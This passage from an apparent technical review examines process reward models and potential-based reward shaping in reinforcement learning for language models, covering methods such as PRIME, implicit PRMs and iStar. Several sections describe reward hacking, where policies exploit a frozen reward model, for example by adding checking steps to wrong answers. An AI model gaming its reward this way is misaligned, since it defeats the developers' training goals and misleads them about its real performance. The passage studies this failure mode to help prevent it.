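Bahrpeyma separates three things a developer might want from such a store: correctly paired potentials, the reward the learner actually received, and a learning target that does not move. Saving both potentials with each step achieves the first two but not the third, because a batch drawn from the store mixes steps from many versions of the potential. Recomputing both potentials with the latest version, as Müller and Kudenko do, gives every step the form that the 1999 theorem requires, but it discards the original reward and changes the target at every retraining.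 Emptying the store whenever the potential changes nearly achieves all three but throws data away. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares these options.

The moving target can cause the same reversal as a mismatch within one answer. Suppose a tabular learner combines steps from different answers, as Q-learning does. It may learn what follows B from recent answers, in which leaving B subtracts 0.35, and the value of the step into B from older ones, in which arriving added 0.4. Its estimate for B is then 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.45, as in the table, even though every stored step keeps its original reward.

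Long answers can create the problem without any stored data. Suppose the training system replaces the PRM while the language model is still writing, and calculates each step's reward with the PRM loaded at the time. The opening step earns 0.3 − 0.5 or 0.9 − 0.5 from the old PRM, and the rest earns 0 − 0.75 or 0 − 0.35 from the new one. Each reward is a correct difference between two scores from one version, yet the expected returns are again −0.15 and 0.45. This is an inference from the algebra, not a documented incident. The remainder is the difference between the old and new scores for the text at the switch, so it is small if retraining barely changed that text's score. A developer who checked the rewards one step at a time would not notice it. Bahrpeyma similarly warns that mixing versions within a multi-step return can break the cancellation.

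The program can prevent this in two ways. It can save each text's score when it reaches that text and subtract the same number when it leaves, as the 2012 construction requires. Or it can wait until the answer is finished and score all of it, including the prompt, with one version of the PRM, old or new.

Rescoring a whole answer also requires that the choice of version not depend on what the policy wrote. Suppose the system scores each answer as soon as it is finished. It subtracts the prompt's old score of 0.5 from short answers, which finish before the switch to the new version, and the new score of 0.6 from long answers, which finish afterwards. Long answers therefore receive an extra penalty of 0.1, regardless of whether they are correct. Using the same version for every answer in the batch removes this penalty.

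### A published guarantee that turned out to be wrong

Claims that a learned potential is safe have failed before. One such claim concerned dynamic potential-based advice, a method that Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues presented in 2015 in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. The method turns any reward function into a changing potential, so that experts don't have to design potentials themselves. The expert states only an ordinary reward, such as +1 for every move to the right.

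It works by learning a second value function, Φ(s, a), alongside the agent's own. This function takes the negative of the expert's reward X(s, a) as its reward. Once it has converged for a fixed policy, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −X(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)].

The shaping reward, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), therefore averages to X(s, a). The agent would receive the expert's reward in expectation and keep the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

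Shaping cannot both preserve the optimal policy and add the expert's reward on average for every expert. If it adds that reward on average, the agent is solving the task with the reward added, which can have a different optimal policy. This is how the bicycle agent learned to ride in circles.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, located the error in the proof by Harutyunyan and colleagues, who had calculated that shaping lowers the value of each action by Φ₀(s, a), the potential at the start of learning. If Φ starts at zero, the agent could then choose the action with the highest shaped value. But that calculation is valid only for the first decision. For a later decision at time t, shaping lowers the value of each action by Φₜ(s, a), the current estimate, which by then reflects the advice. Because Φₜ differs between actions,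 the action with the highest shaped value may not be the best one.

The original experiments could not have revealed this, because the advice in them was always helpful. In one, an agent had to reach the bottom right corner of a 20-by-20 grid, and the advice rewarded moves right and down. In the other, an agent had to balance a pole on a cart, and the advice rewarded pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. In both tasks, agents learned faster with the translated advice than without advice. On the grid, an agent that received the expert's reward directly got worse over time as it discovered a loop, so the translation seemed to have solved the bicycle problem.

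Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice on a four-square grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a discount factor of 0.3, and an expert who gave +1 for moving away from the goal. This advice can mislead an agent that receives the expert's reward on average. From a square next to the goal, stepping in earns 1, while stepping away, coming back and then stepping in earns 1 + 0 + 0.3² × 1 = 1.09. Over 50 runs, agents with the translated advice failed to converge to the shortest route. Raising the initial exploration rate from 10% of moves to 30% or 50% did not help.

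They then corrected the method by having the agent add Φₜ(s, a) back before choosing an action. The corrected agents found the shortest route despite the bad advice. But with good advice, they learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Φ learns from the negative of the expert's reward, so its value for a recommended action starts at zero and keeps falling. The agent therefore adds back a lower value than the ones that shaped its earlier rewards, which discourages the actions that the expert recommends.

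Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping, does not change the reward. The agent learns its ordinary values Q from the task and chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a). The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after each episode until it reaches zero. The advice then has no further influence, so the agent can converge to the optimal policy of the original task. On the four-square grid, agents reached the shortest route with bad advice and learned slightly faster with good advice. The gains from good advice were clearer on the larger grid and on the pole-balancing task, where the researchers did not test bad advice. They also chose how quickly the advice faded according to its quality, which requires knowing whether the advice is good. On the small grid, bad advice faded over 5 episodes and good advice over 50.

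This precedent is less damaging to retrained PRMs than it may seem, because the flaw came from a potential that depended on the action, and a potential computed from the text so far does not. Learning Φₜ during training made the problem worse only because it moved Φₜ away from its initial value of zero, which was harmless.

But an off-by-one indexing error can reproduce the flaw in a language-model system. A PRM's score for step A is a score for the text that ends with A. If the program stores it as the potential of the state in which the policy chose A, every potential moves forward by one place. The term left over at the end is then the score of the first step instead of the score of the prompt. With the retrained scores, the returns would be 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05 for A and 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05 for B, so the policy would have no reason to prefer A. A perfectly accurate PRM would make both returns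 zero, which would remove the learning signal for the choice between A and B.

### When the PRM is fixed within each update round

Suppose a developer avoids these mistakes by using one version of the PRM to score every answer in a batch from start to finish, giving finished answers a potential of zero, and retraining only between rounds. Within a round, the enlarged state is then the text plus numbers that don't change while the policy is writing, so the 1999 theorem applies to the text alone. The developer therefore doesn't need to freeze the PRM for the whole of training to preserve which policy is best in a given round.

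The order of retraining and scoring still matters. If a developer retrains the PRM on a batch and then uses it to score the same batch, the PRM is fixed while it scores, but it has already been trained on how those answers ended. Its score for an early part of an answer can therefore depend slightly on what the policy wrote later.

Suppose a PRM has memorised the batch, so that its score for a text is the success rate of the answers containing that text. If n answers share the text, each answer's own outcome contributes 1/n of the score that shaping subtracts from its reward-to-go. The other outcomes do not depend on which token this answer chose next, so they do not affect the average update. The answer's own outcome does depend on that token, so subtracting it shrinks the expected update to 1 − 1/n of its proper size. With eight answers to a prompt, the expected update for the opening step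 is seven eighths of its proper size. Later in a long answer, where no other answer shares the same text, n is 1 and the update is zero. A real PRM generalises and would not memorise a batch this fully, but scoring before retraining avoids the problem entirely.

Bahrpeyma notes that algorithms that use only fresh data avoid the problems of stored data but can still do worse when a critic, a learned estimate of future reward, lags behind a changing potential. Under the old PRM, the correct shaped value after step B is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5. Under the new one, it is 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05. A critic trained in earlier rounds therefore starts the next round with an error of 0.55 after step B, which is more than the whole difference between A and B. Plain REINFORCE has no critic, so it avoids this error. The round-by-round argument also treats each version of the PRM as fixed, so it does not address whether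 a policy could gain by influencing the next version.

Freezing the PRM removes all these difficulties, but then the developer cannot correct a score like the 0.9 for step B. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Bahrpeyma measured whether the protection outweighs this drawback. Bahrpeyma proposes that anyone who claims a benefit from a changing potential should compare it with no shaping, with the best available fixed potential, and with the same method after switching off its updates. For a PRM, the last comparison would separate the benefit of retraining from the benefit of having a PRM at all.

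## The case for retraining the process reward model during policy training

Some developers retrain PRMs because a frozen PRM becomes less accurate as the policy changes, a reason that has little to do with invariance. A PRM learns from a particular set of answers and is reliable only on similar ones. Policy training favours whatever the PRM scores highly, including answers it overrates. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that optimising against a fixed reward model eventually leads to reward hacking, so the reward model has to keep learning from the policy's new answers.

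Suppose that in the PRM's training data, answers that include a checking step are right 80% of the time and other answers 50%, so the PRM learns to score checking steps highly. The policy then learns to add one to every answer, even the wrong ones, until answers with a checking step are right only 55% of the time. A frozen PRM would still score them at about 0.8, while retraining on the new answers would lower the score to about 0.55. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists this kind of change in the data, called distribution shift, as a key trigger of reward hacking, and retraining as an important remedy. The damage can be severe. In *PAPO* (2026), a model trained for 1,000 steps on a PRM's rewards alone ended up with 2.4% accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

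This argument barely relies on the shaping theorems. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites the 1999 paper in its introduction, but only as an example of intermediate rewards in simulated games. The argument is strongest where the theorems' guarantee does not apply. With potential-based shaping, the policy could not raise its return by inflating the PRM's scores, so an outdated PRM would only slow learning. Exploitation becomes a danger when the scores themselves count as rewards.

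### Training a PRM on outcomes alone

Retraining an ordinary PRM requires new step labels in every round. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, describe the usual automatic method, which completes an answer several times from each step and counts how many completions are correct. With 10 steps and 8 completions per step, labelling one answer requires 80 completions. They estimate that collecting labels this way takes 38.8 times as much computation as training a model on outcome labels.

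Their alternative is the implicit PRM. It consists of a language model π_φ that learns and a reference model π_ref that stays fixed. The score of a whole answer y is

r(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)],

where β is a small constant. A logistic function σ turns this score into a predicted probability that the answer is correct. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the prediction and the outcome o, which is 1 or 0:

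loss = −[o log σ(r(y)) + (1 − o) log(1 − σ(r(y)))].

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. Each term, β log [π_φ(token) / π_ref(token)], is the reward for that token. With β = 0.05, a token twice as likely under π_φ as under π_ref gets a reward of 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. Forty such tokens would raise the predicted chance of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.8.

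Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of these rewards is a kind of average of the final score. If q is the total for the text so far, then

q = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)],

where the expectation is over the ways the reference model might complete the text. To see why, note that exp(r(y)/β) is just the ratio π_φ(y)/π_ref(y). Averaging over the reference model's completions multiplies each ratio by the completion's probability under π_ref, which cancels that part of the denominator. The probabilities of the completions under π_φ remain, and these sum to 1. What is left is the ratio for the text so far. The result lies between the mean and the maximum of the final scores.

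This identity holds for any two language models, even if neither has learned anything about correctness, so it doesn't show that the token rewards are accurate. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) makes a related criticism, that training fits the score of the whole answer while the PRM is used to score partial ones. The average is also over the reference model's completions, which may succeed more or less often than the current policy's.

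### One update round in PRIME

Cui and colleagues built their training method, PRIME, on the implicit PRM because the verifier already supplies all the labels it needs. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 230,000 examples. One copy of the result becomes the policy, another becomes the PRM, and a third stays fixed as the reference model. Since the PRM and the reference start out identical, every token reward is zero at first. Each update round then has seven steps:

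1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 prompts.
2. The verifier gives each mathematics answer 1 or 0, and gives each program the fraction of tests it passes.
3. A filter drops prompts that are too easy or too hard. According to the documentation of the published code, *PRIME* (2025), it keeps those with an accuracy between 0.2 and 0.8. For mathematics, that means one, two or three correct answers out of four.
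4. The PRM and the reference model process each remaining answer, which yields the token rewards.
5. The program updates the PRM by cross-entropy on the same answers and their outcomes.
6. The program computes advantages. It subtracts the average outcome of the other answers to the prompt from each answer's own outcome. To this it adds the token rewards from the current token to the end, after subtracting a baseline from each of them.
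7. The program updates the policy with the clipped objective of PPO, a standard algorithm, which limits how far one update can move it.

The paper is inconsistent about the order of steps 4 and 5. In the main text, Cui and colleagues update the PRM and then calculate token rewards, but their algorithm listing puts the scoring first. Their ablation shows that PRIME by default scores each batch once, with the PRM from before the update, and the documentation gives the same order. An answer's own outcome therefore does not influence its scores. In a variant, they scored the batch again after the update. The PRM was then more accurate on those answers, as expected after training on them, but the policy's outcome rewards were about the same.

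### Results against outcome reward alone

Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with outcome-only training on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks. They combined PRIME with four algorithms that differ mainly in how they estimate advantages. RLOO, their default, compares each answer with the others to the same prompt, GRPO normalises rewards across all answers to a prompt, and PPO uses a critic. The table shows average accuracy in per cent after 240 steps.

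| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With PRIME's token rewards |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

The model's accuracy before this training was 28.8%. With RLOO, PRIME reached the outcome-only run's final training reward in 40% of the steps, which Cui and colleagues report as a 2.5-fold gain in sample efficiency. PRIME's final training reward was 6.9% higher than the outcome-only run's.

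The headline gap of 4.1 points may be too large. The seven scores listed for outcome-only RLOO average 38.1, not 36.9, so either the average or one of the scores is wrong. If the scores are right, the gap is 2.9 points. The other gaps range from 1.7 to 3.6 points. Small differences should be treated with caution because one benchmark, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the seven-benchmark average by almost half a point.

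Wu and colleagues reran PRIME on smaller models and found no consistent advantage over outcome-only RLOO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, PRIME averaged 29.9% on mathematics, against 31.7% for RLOO, and 25.2% on programming, against 24.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, PRIME scored slightly higher than RLOO on mathematics (39.3% against 38.4%) but much lower on programming (31.1% against 35.5%). This was not an exact replication, because they used only 7,000 training problems for each subject and were testing PRIME as a baseline for their own method.

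The rePIRL method also alternates between updating the PRM and the policy. It trains the PRM to score solutions written by a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, above the policy's failed attempts. rePIRL had the highest average score in all four comparisons, beating outcome-only RLOO by 1.8 to 4.3 points. The stronger model's solutions gave rePIRL information that plain RLOO lacked, but fine-tuning on those solutions before running RLOO still did worse than rePIRL in every case.

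One of Cui and colleagues' experiments shows that their method relies little on invariance. Instead of adding the token rewards, they subtracted the PRM's running total from the outcome reward at each token. For REINFORCE, this is the same as potential-based shaping with a terminal potential of zero, so the theorems guarantee that it preserves the optimal policy. This version averaged 36.6%, compared with 36.0% for REINFORCE without a PRM and 37.8% for the version they adopted, which adds the token rewards. They concluded that a PRM works better as a source of rewards than as a baseline.

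### Retrained and frozen PRMs compared

To test retraining directly, Cui and colleagues trained a separate PRM, EurusPRM, on another 500,000 examples generated by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. In one run they kept retraining it on the policy's answers, and in another they froze it. A third run used the default PRM, which starts as a copy of the initial policy and learns only from the policy's answers. They measured accuracy by comparing the PRM's scores for paired correct and incorrect answers.

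Cui and colleagues published the results as curves, without a table of final values. The frozen EurusPRM's accuracy started high but fell gradually during training, while that of the retrained PRMs rose. Over a little more than 200 steps, the policy trained with the retrained EurusPRM did better than the one trained with the frozen version on training reward and on the test benchmarks. The default PRM, which started from the same model as the policy, did best, even though it had seen the least data. Cui and colleagues suspect that this shared starting point reduces distribution shift.

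Bahrpeyma asks for a comparison with updates switched off, and the two EurusPRM runs provide one. They support retraining. But accuracy was measured on whole answers, so it doesn't show whether the scores for individual steps improved. Falling accuracy also doesn't prove that the policy was exploiting the PRM, because an improving policy may make mistakes that are harder to detect.

Cui and colleagues also count their main result as evidence for retraining. If they froze the default PRM at the start, every token reward would stay at zero, so outcome-only training is equivalent to PRIME without PRM updates. The equivalence is correct, but their result compares a retrained PRM with no PRM rewards at all.

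*RL Tango* (2025) also tests a frozen PRM. The PRM is a language model that writes a verdict on each reasoning step and is trained with reinforcement learning to make its overall verdict match the outcome. In the main experiments, it is updated once for every three policy updates. The test used 1.5-billion-parameter models and a simple task, joining the last letters of a list of words. With a frozen PRM, the policy made no progress for the first 20 training steps and finished below outcome-only training, while with a retrained PRM it finished above. The frozen PRM was inaccurate from the start, so the experiment shows that a poor PRM can mislead a policy, but not that a good one becomes outdated.

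Two experiments support the distribution-shift argument for models that judge whole answers. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), freezing the judging model lowered the policy's results on all five benchmarks, and the judge's error rate rose as the policy improved. In *V1* (2026), a single model learned both to write programs and to compare them. It did better on every benchmark when it learned to compare using its own current programs rather than programs the base model had written in advance.

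However, Wu and colleagues found that a PRM can be useful without being retrained in every training run. They trained a PRM together with a policy, then froze the PRM and used it to train a fresh copy of the base model on a new set of mathematics problems, with no outcome reward. The result was comparable to training with the outcome reward. The frozen PRM may have worked because it had already learned from an earlier policy that started from the same base model.

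### Retraining a PRM for agents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapted the approach to agents that act over many turns, for example by shopping on a simulated website. Their method, iStar, alternates between updating an implicit PRM and updating the policy. The PRM gives one reward per turn, covering both the agent's reasoning and its action:

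r(turn) = β log [π_φ(turn) / π_old(turn)].

The reference model π_old is the policy before the current update, so a turn's reward can change from one round to the next even if the PRM stays the same. PRIME's default reference, by contrast, never changes.

The PRM learns from pairs of runs in which one did better than the other. Its loss is −log σ(r(better run) − r(worse run)), where a run's score r is the sum of its turn rewards. Training requires only a ranking of runs, so iStar also works on tasks without a clear right answer, such as negotiation. The advantage of a turn combines a term for the outcome of the whole run with a term for that turn's reward, both normalised within a group of runs on the same task. Liu and colleagues say in their introduction that the rewards come from the updated PRM, but in their method section they specify the PRM from the previous training step.

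On WebShop, the shopping task, iStar succeeded 86.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for PRIME and 77.4% for outcome-only RLOO, averaged over three runs each. PRIME kept up with iStar early in training but then stopped improving and fluctuated sharply. Liu and colleagues blame its token-level rewards, which they consider too noisy for long runs. In a single-run ablation, rewarding tokens instead of turns lowered iStar's success rate from 89.1% to 82.0%, close to PRIME's. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports a similar pattern in dialogue, where the sums for each turn stabilized quickly while the token rewards remained erratic.

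Liu and colleagues did not run PRIME on their other two tasks. On VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, iStar succeeded in 91.7% of cases, compared with 86.3% for outcome-only RLOO. On SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations scored on a ten-point scale, iStar improved on the best outcome-only results from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16. These gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points are about 2% and 7%, though the paper reports them as 14% and 48%.

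Liu and colleagues argue that training both models on the current policy's runs keeps the PRM's rewards suited to the agent's behaviour. But their ablation table has no run with a frozen PRM, so the size of this effect is unknown. The comparison with PRIME doesn't show it either, because both methods retrain the PRM.

### What retraining costs

Reducing the number of training steps does not reduce training time proportionally. When Wu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, outcome-only RLOO took 9 hours, rePIRL took 13.3, and PRIME took 14.6, about 1.6 times as long as RLOO. If the same ratio applied to Cui and colleagues' larger model, the 2.5-fold saving in steps would shrink to about a 1.5-fold saving in time.

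Much of the extra time may come from using a PRM at all. In *PRPO* (2026), adding an off-the-shelf PRM increased the time per training step by 73%, from 46.8 to 80.8 units. An implicit PRM also takes more compute to run than an ordinary one, because every score requires two language models. Cui and colleagues found that the policy's own earlier probabilities could replace the separate reference model, with similar training rewards.

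Training two models together can also be unstable. In *RL Tango*, most of the policy's early answers were wrong, and the PRM quickly learned to classify every answer as wrong. Giving more weight to the rarer kind of answer solved the problem. Wu and colleagues saw instability in preliminary experiments too, and reduced it by treating the policy's correct answers as additional expert solutions.

### Higher scores and the optimal policy

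None of these results shows that process rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged, because a test score after 240 steps measures only the policy's performance at that point in training. PRIME's average score rose from 41.0% at step 240 to 43.9% at step 592, so the main comparison ended well before the policy stopped improving.

A reward that changes the optimal policy can still speed up early learning. Suppose a policy trained only on outcome rewards has a success rate of 37% after 240 steps and would eventually reach 90%. With process rewards, it reaches 41% after 240 steps but would never exceed 80%. A comparison at step 240 favours the process rewards. Zhao and colleagues' higher success rates without invariance illustrate the early advantage, but not the lower final success rate.

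*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes video-editing agents trained on a reward that combined the outcome with a process reward of fixed weight. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. Late in training, the agents still gathered evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result. A comparison that ended at update 30 would not have shown this problem.

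The remedy there was to reduce the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30, without retraining anything. After that, the outcome is the only reward, so the optimal policy is the right one, although the earlier rewards may still affect whether training reaches it. *RL Tango* both retrains the PRM and reduces the weight of the step rewards, from 0.1 to 0.001 when used with GRPO. PRIME keeps its token rewards at full weight throughout, so whether it preserves the optimal policy depends on the sum of those rewards over a whole answer.

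## First dispute: whether process rewards in use are differences of a potential

Many papers on process rewards cite the 1999 theorem, but the rewards they use are not necessarily potential-based shaping. Even before retraining, invariance of the optimal policy depends on whether a system's process rewards add up to the same total for every answer to a prompt.

### One inaccurate PRM, used in three ways

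In the two-branch example, the policy succeeds with probability 0.8 after A and 0.4 after B, but the inaccurate PRM scores A 0.3 and B 0.9. The crudest way to use these scores is to add them directly to the reward. If only the first step's score is added, the expected returns are 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 for A and 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 for B, so maximizing return favors B, the worse step.

If every step receives a score, unnecessary steps also add reward. Three such steps scoring 0.4 each add a total of 1.2, which is more than the verifier gives for a correct answer. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions generated by language models, warns that even a bonus the agent can collect only once may change which run the agent prefers. The paper does not claim that its own rewards preserve the optimal policy.

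Rewarding changes in the score removes the dependence on length because the intermediate scores cancel, but the score of the finished answer remains. Suppose the PRM scores answers through A at 0.6 if they are right and 0.1 if they are wrong, and answers through B at 1.0 and 0.95. The expected final score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50 after A and 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.97 after B. Adding the outcome reward and subtracting the prompt's score of 0.5 gives 0.80 for A and 0.87 for B, so the policy again chooses B. This PRM ranks right answers above wrong ones within each branch, but it scores even wrong answers through B above right answers through A.

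Setting the potential of finished answers to zero removes this last term and restores A's lead of 0.4.

### What PRIME's token rewards add up to

An implicit PRM's token rewards are scaled log-ratios between the trained and the reference model, so they sum to the log-ratio for the whole answer,

r(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)].

Training fits this score, r(y), to the verifier's verdict. Yuan and colleagues define the reward of a step as the difference between successive running totals, so it has the potential-based form, with a potential of zero at the prompt. But the potential of a finished answer is r(y), which varies from answer to answer.

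Write q for the running total before a given token. The token rewards from there to the end add up to r(y) − q, so in PRIME's REINFORCE version the token's weight is

outcome + r(y) − q.

Since q does not depend on which token comes next, it is a baseline and does not affect the expected update. On average, PRIME therefore trains the policy as if it gave a single reward at the end. That reward is the outcome reward plus r(y), a learned outcome score that changes whenever the PRM does. The default RLOO version also subtracts an average from every token's reward, which adds a term that depends on the answer's length.

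The same algebra applies to the experiment in which Cui and colleagues used the running total only as a baseline. Each token's weight was then the outcome minus q, which differs from the weight in the version they adopted by r(y), the learned score of the finished answer. If the adopted version's lead of 1.2 points is real, it came from r(y), which is also the term that breaks invariance. However, the lead is small, and the clipping in PPO's objective makes the algebra approximate. The learned score may help because the verifier gives all right answers the same score, while the PRM can give higher scores to those that resemble right answers to other prompts.

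### When a learned final score leaves the optimum alone

If a policy could write any text, an optimal one would still give a right answer as long as the PRM scored no wrong answer 1 or more above the best-scored right answer, because the verifier adds a reward of 1 for a right answer. The set of optimal policies would shrink, because the verifier rewards all right answers equally and the PRM does not, but every policy left in the set would still answer correctly.

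The two-branch example meets this condition, since the best right answer scores 1.0 and the best wrong one 0.95. A perfect policy would take B and always finish correctly. The actual policy finishes correctly only 40% of the time after B, so its preference for B halves its accuracy. Language models in training are closer to this imperfect policy than to the perfect one.

To preserve the ranking of imperfect policies in general, the learned score has to depend only on the verdict. If it is a for every right answer to a prompt and b for every wrong one, the return is

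outcome + r(y) = b + (1 + a − b) × outcome,

which rescales the outcome reward and adds a constant. The ranking survives if a − b is greater than −1, even if a and b change in every update round. Training pushes the scores of right answers up and those of wrong answers down, so it moves r(y) in this direction. But it gives no assurance that all right answers will score alike.

The scores of an implicit PRM also have no fixed upper limit. With PRIME's β of 0.05, a wrong answer scores 1 higher than a right one if its total log-ratio is 20 higher. If both answers are 500 tokens long, that is a difference of 0.04 per token, which means the probability ratio only has to be about 4% higher on the average token of the wrong answer. A slight bias toward a writing style could add up to that much.

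A developer can avoid rewarding wrong answers by giving the learned score only to answers the verifier accepts. This would suit the kind of score described in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which measures whether a chain of reasoning is coherent, well organised and free of redundancy. To separate quality from correctness, they trained the scoring model on 103,000 pairs of reasoning traces that all led to verified answers. They report gains of up to 3.9% from using it in reinforcement learning. If the score went only to accepted answers and stayed above −1, a perfect policy would still be correct. An imperfect policy might still earn more reward by succeeding less often but with better-looking reasoning.

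### Accurate totals and accurate steps

The central criticism in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* is that fitting the total well does not ensure good rewards for individual tokens. If an answer's total is 0.6, the training loss is the same whether the credit falls on its opening step, its last line or a formatting habit. The paper calls token credit "weakly identified", which is accurate because the running total at any point is tied to the final scores of all possible completions. Scores for every completion would determine how the total is split among tokens, but training uses scores for only a few.

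The paper instead trains the PRM at every token. It divides the running total by the number of tokens so far and pushes this average above a margin if the final answer is right, and below the negative of that margin if it is wrong. ProcessBench tests whether a PRM can find the first mistake in a solution. With Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, the F1 score on this benchmark rose from 25.4 for an ordinary implicit PRM to 39.1. Accuracy at picking the best of several answers rose less, from 26.3 to 28.1.

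Despite these gains, the reward is not invariant, because the differences between successive values still add up to the learned value of the finished answer unless the program replaces that value with zero. This sum can also depend on the answer's length, because training constrains the average per token while the rewards are differences of the undivided total. An average of 0.01 gives a total of 2 after 200 tokens and 4 after 400. The paper's Monte Carlo formula for advantages, the outcome minus the current value, avoids the problem because it does not include the final learned value. Its one-step formula, as written, includes that value in the last token's reward.

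Dividing the reward badly between tokens does not break invariance. In REINFORCE, only the total reward affects the average update, and misplaced credit adds noise. How well a PRM finds mistakes therefore does not determine whether it changes the optimum.

### Progress measured under a second policy

Before implicit PRMs became common in training, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rewarding Progress* to reward each step by the change it makes in the chance of success. They measure this chance under a second policy, the prover, which tries to complete the partial answer.

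In the two-branch example, suppose a prover opens with A two times in three and with B otherwise, and succeeds 30% of the time after A and 90% after B. From the prompt, its chance of success is 2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.5. The PRM's scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 then exactly match this prover's chances of success, but not the policy's.

If these progress rewards are exact and the program adds them up, they are harmless. Once an answer is finished, the prover has nothing left to write, so its chance of success is 1 or 0, the same as the outcome reward. The progress rewards therefore sum to the outcome minus 0.5. With a weight of α on them, the return is

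outcome + α(outcome − 0.5) = (1 + α) × outcome − 0.5α.

This only rescales the outcome reward. With α = 1, A has an expected return of 1.1 and B has 0.3, so the gap between them is twice the original. A learned PRM that estimates progress imperfectly would end in a learned score instead, which has the problems described above.

But Setlur and colleagues do not add them up. Their objective takes the partial answers from the previous version of the policy, so it ignores how a step affects which partial answers come later. The resulting formula weights each step by the policy's own chance of success after it, plus α times the progress of that step alone. This is 0.8 − 0.2α for A and 0.4 + 0.4α for B, so the policy prefers B when α exceeds 2/3. They cite the 1999 paper as a precedent for adding such a bonus, but no later term in their objective cancels it.

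This is deliberate. They show that if the prover is the policy itself, its progress rewards produce the same policy-gradient update as the outcome reward, up to a factor of 1 + α, because the rest is a baseline. They therefore need a different prover, so that a useful step is rewarded even in an answer that ends wrong, which they hope helps the policy explore. A prover that succeeds from anywhere doesn't help, because its chances of success hardly change from step to step, so its rewards would not distinguish, for example, a useful step from one that merely restates the question. A very weak prover has a similar problem. A good prover's rewards differ between the policy's steps and rank them broadly as the policy's own progress rewards would, and such a prover can be weaker than the policy.

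In experiments on models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, Setlur and colleagues report accuracy gains of more than 6% and a five- to sixfold gain in sample efficiency over training with a learned outcome reward model. The method relies on the prover agreeing with the policy rather than on the theorem. In the two-branch example, the prover disagrees with the policy about A and B, so the ranking stays correct only if α is small.

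### Credit for the next step only

Several newer methods also use one-step differences. *PGPO* (2026), a method for multi-turn agents, estimates potentials from groups of runs and turns their one-step differences into an advantage signal. It claims only to be inspired by potential-based shaping. iStar, the agent method with a retrained implicit PRM, likewise credits each turn with that turn's reward. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* applies one-step differences to likely tokens that the policy did not write, since no text follows those tokens and there are no later rewards to sum.

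*TACO* (2026) states the theorem in full for agents that use tools. Its potential is the correctness of a probe answer at a given point, and its process reward is the change in that potential across a tool call. But that reward is a single difference that no later term cancels, so if a tool call raises the potential from 0.3 to 0.9, the agent keeps the 0.6. The paper calls its result a soundness argument, not an end-to-end guarantee, but for other reasons. It normalises rewards within groups of runs, and its probe only approximates the value of a state.

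*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) tests how heavily later rewards must be weighted to preserve the optimal policy. An agent has to identify a hidden target by calling tools that return noisy evidence, with a penalty for each call. The task is small enough to calculate the best policy exactly. A hand-written verifier rewards each call for how much it increases confidence in the answer, and a credit discount sets how heavily later rewards count towards the current action. At 0, each action is credited only with its own reward. At 1, the expected sum of rewards equals the expected outcome up to a constant.

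With a discount of 0, the trained models behaved most like a greedy rule that looks one step ahead. As the researchers raised the discount, agreement with the best policy overtook agreement with the greedy rule between 0.5 and 0.7. The process rewards stopped favouring wrong actions on the test cases between 0.90 and 0.95, and behaviour hardly changed after that. With potential-based shaping, the models stayed close to the best policy even when the researchers perturbed the potential. A pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters showed the same contrast between outcome rewards and one-step rewards. The tasks were small and the verifier was not a learned model, but the result matches the algebra. A partial sum is not enough in general, but a nearly complete sum was enough in these experiments.

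### Conditional reward modelling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, derive their process reward directly from the 1999 theorem. Their PRM estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the first to go irreparably wrong, given that the earlier steps were fine. The estimated probability that nothing has gone wrong by step t is then

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

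They choose log S(t) as the potential, so the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). If h is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 in a three-step answer, the rewards are about −0.11, −0.22 and −0.05. These rewards sum to about −0.38, which is log S(3), since S(3) = 0.684.

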